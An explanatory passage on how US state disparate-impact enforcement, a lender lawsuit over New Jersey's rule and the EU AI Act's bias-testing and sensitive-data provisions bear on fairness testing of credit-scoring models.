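Some states enforce their own disparate-impact rules. On September 17, 2026, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance on civil rights protections in lending, housing and other areas. According to *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (Smith, 2026), the attorneys general intend to keep enforcing both federal and state protections. Lenders that operate nationally therefore have reason to keep testing their models for disparities. Several industry groups asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders could continue inferring applicants' race for such tests, partly because other laws still impose disparate-impact liability.

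New Jersey has adopted a disparate-impact rule, and the Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike it down. The association argues that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices, which federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

That argument has force against group cutoffs but less against a search for a better model, because the lender can apply the selected model to everyone without considering their race. But the lender would still have compared the models by their effects on different races. If courts decided that this comparison was unlawful, lenders would lose their main method for reducing gaps without using group membership in individual decisions.

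### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Developers of these systems must examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination prohibited by EU law, and take suitable steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The article that sets out this duty does not specify a measure of fairness, so a developer could examine error rates, approval rates or something else.

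Another provision, closer to separation, requires the instructions for a high-risk system to describe, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups of people. Publishing each group's true and false positive rates would be one way to do this, but the provision does not require those rates to be equal.

These duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026. The National Law Review reports that the start date for credit assessment and other stand-alone high-risk uses moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027.

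The Act gives developers more room to test for ethnic bias than American lenders have outside mortgages. EU data protection law normally restricts the use of especially sensitive data, including ethnic origin, religion and health. As originally passed, the Act let developers of high-risk systems use such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but only if other data, such as artificial records, would not work. They had to delete the sensitive data once they had corrected the bias. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the amendment extends the legal basis for some of this testing. Age and sex are not classed as especially sensitive, so these restrictions do not apply to them.

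A lender that is allowed to test for bias is not necessarily allowed to set a separate cutoff for each ethnic group. Separate cutoffs would require the lender to know every new applicant's ethnicity for as long as it used the system, which would be hard to reconcile with a duty to delete the data after correcting the bias. Training a fairer model fits the Act better, because the lender needs the sensitive data only while it builds and tests the model.
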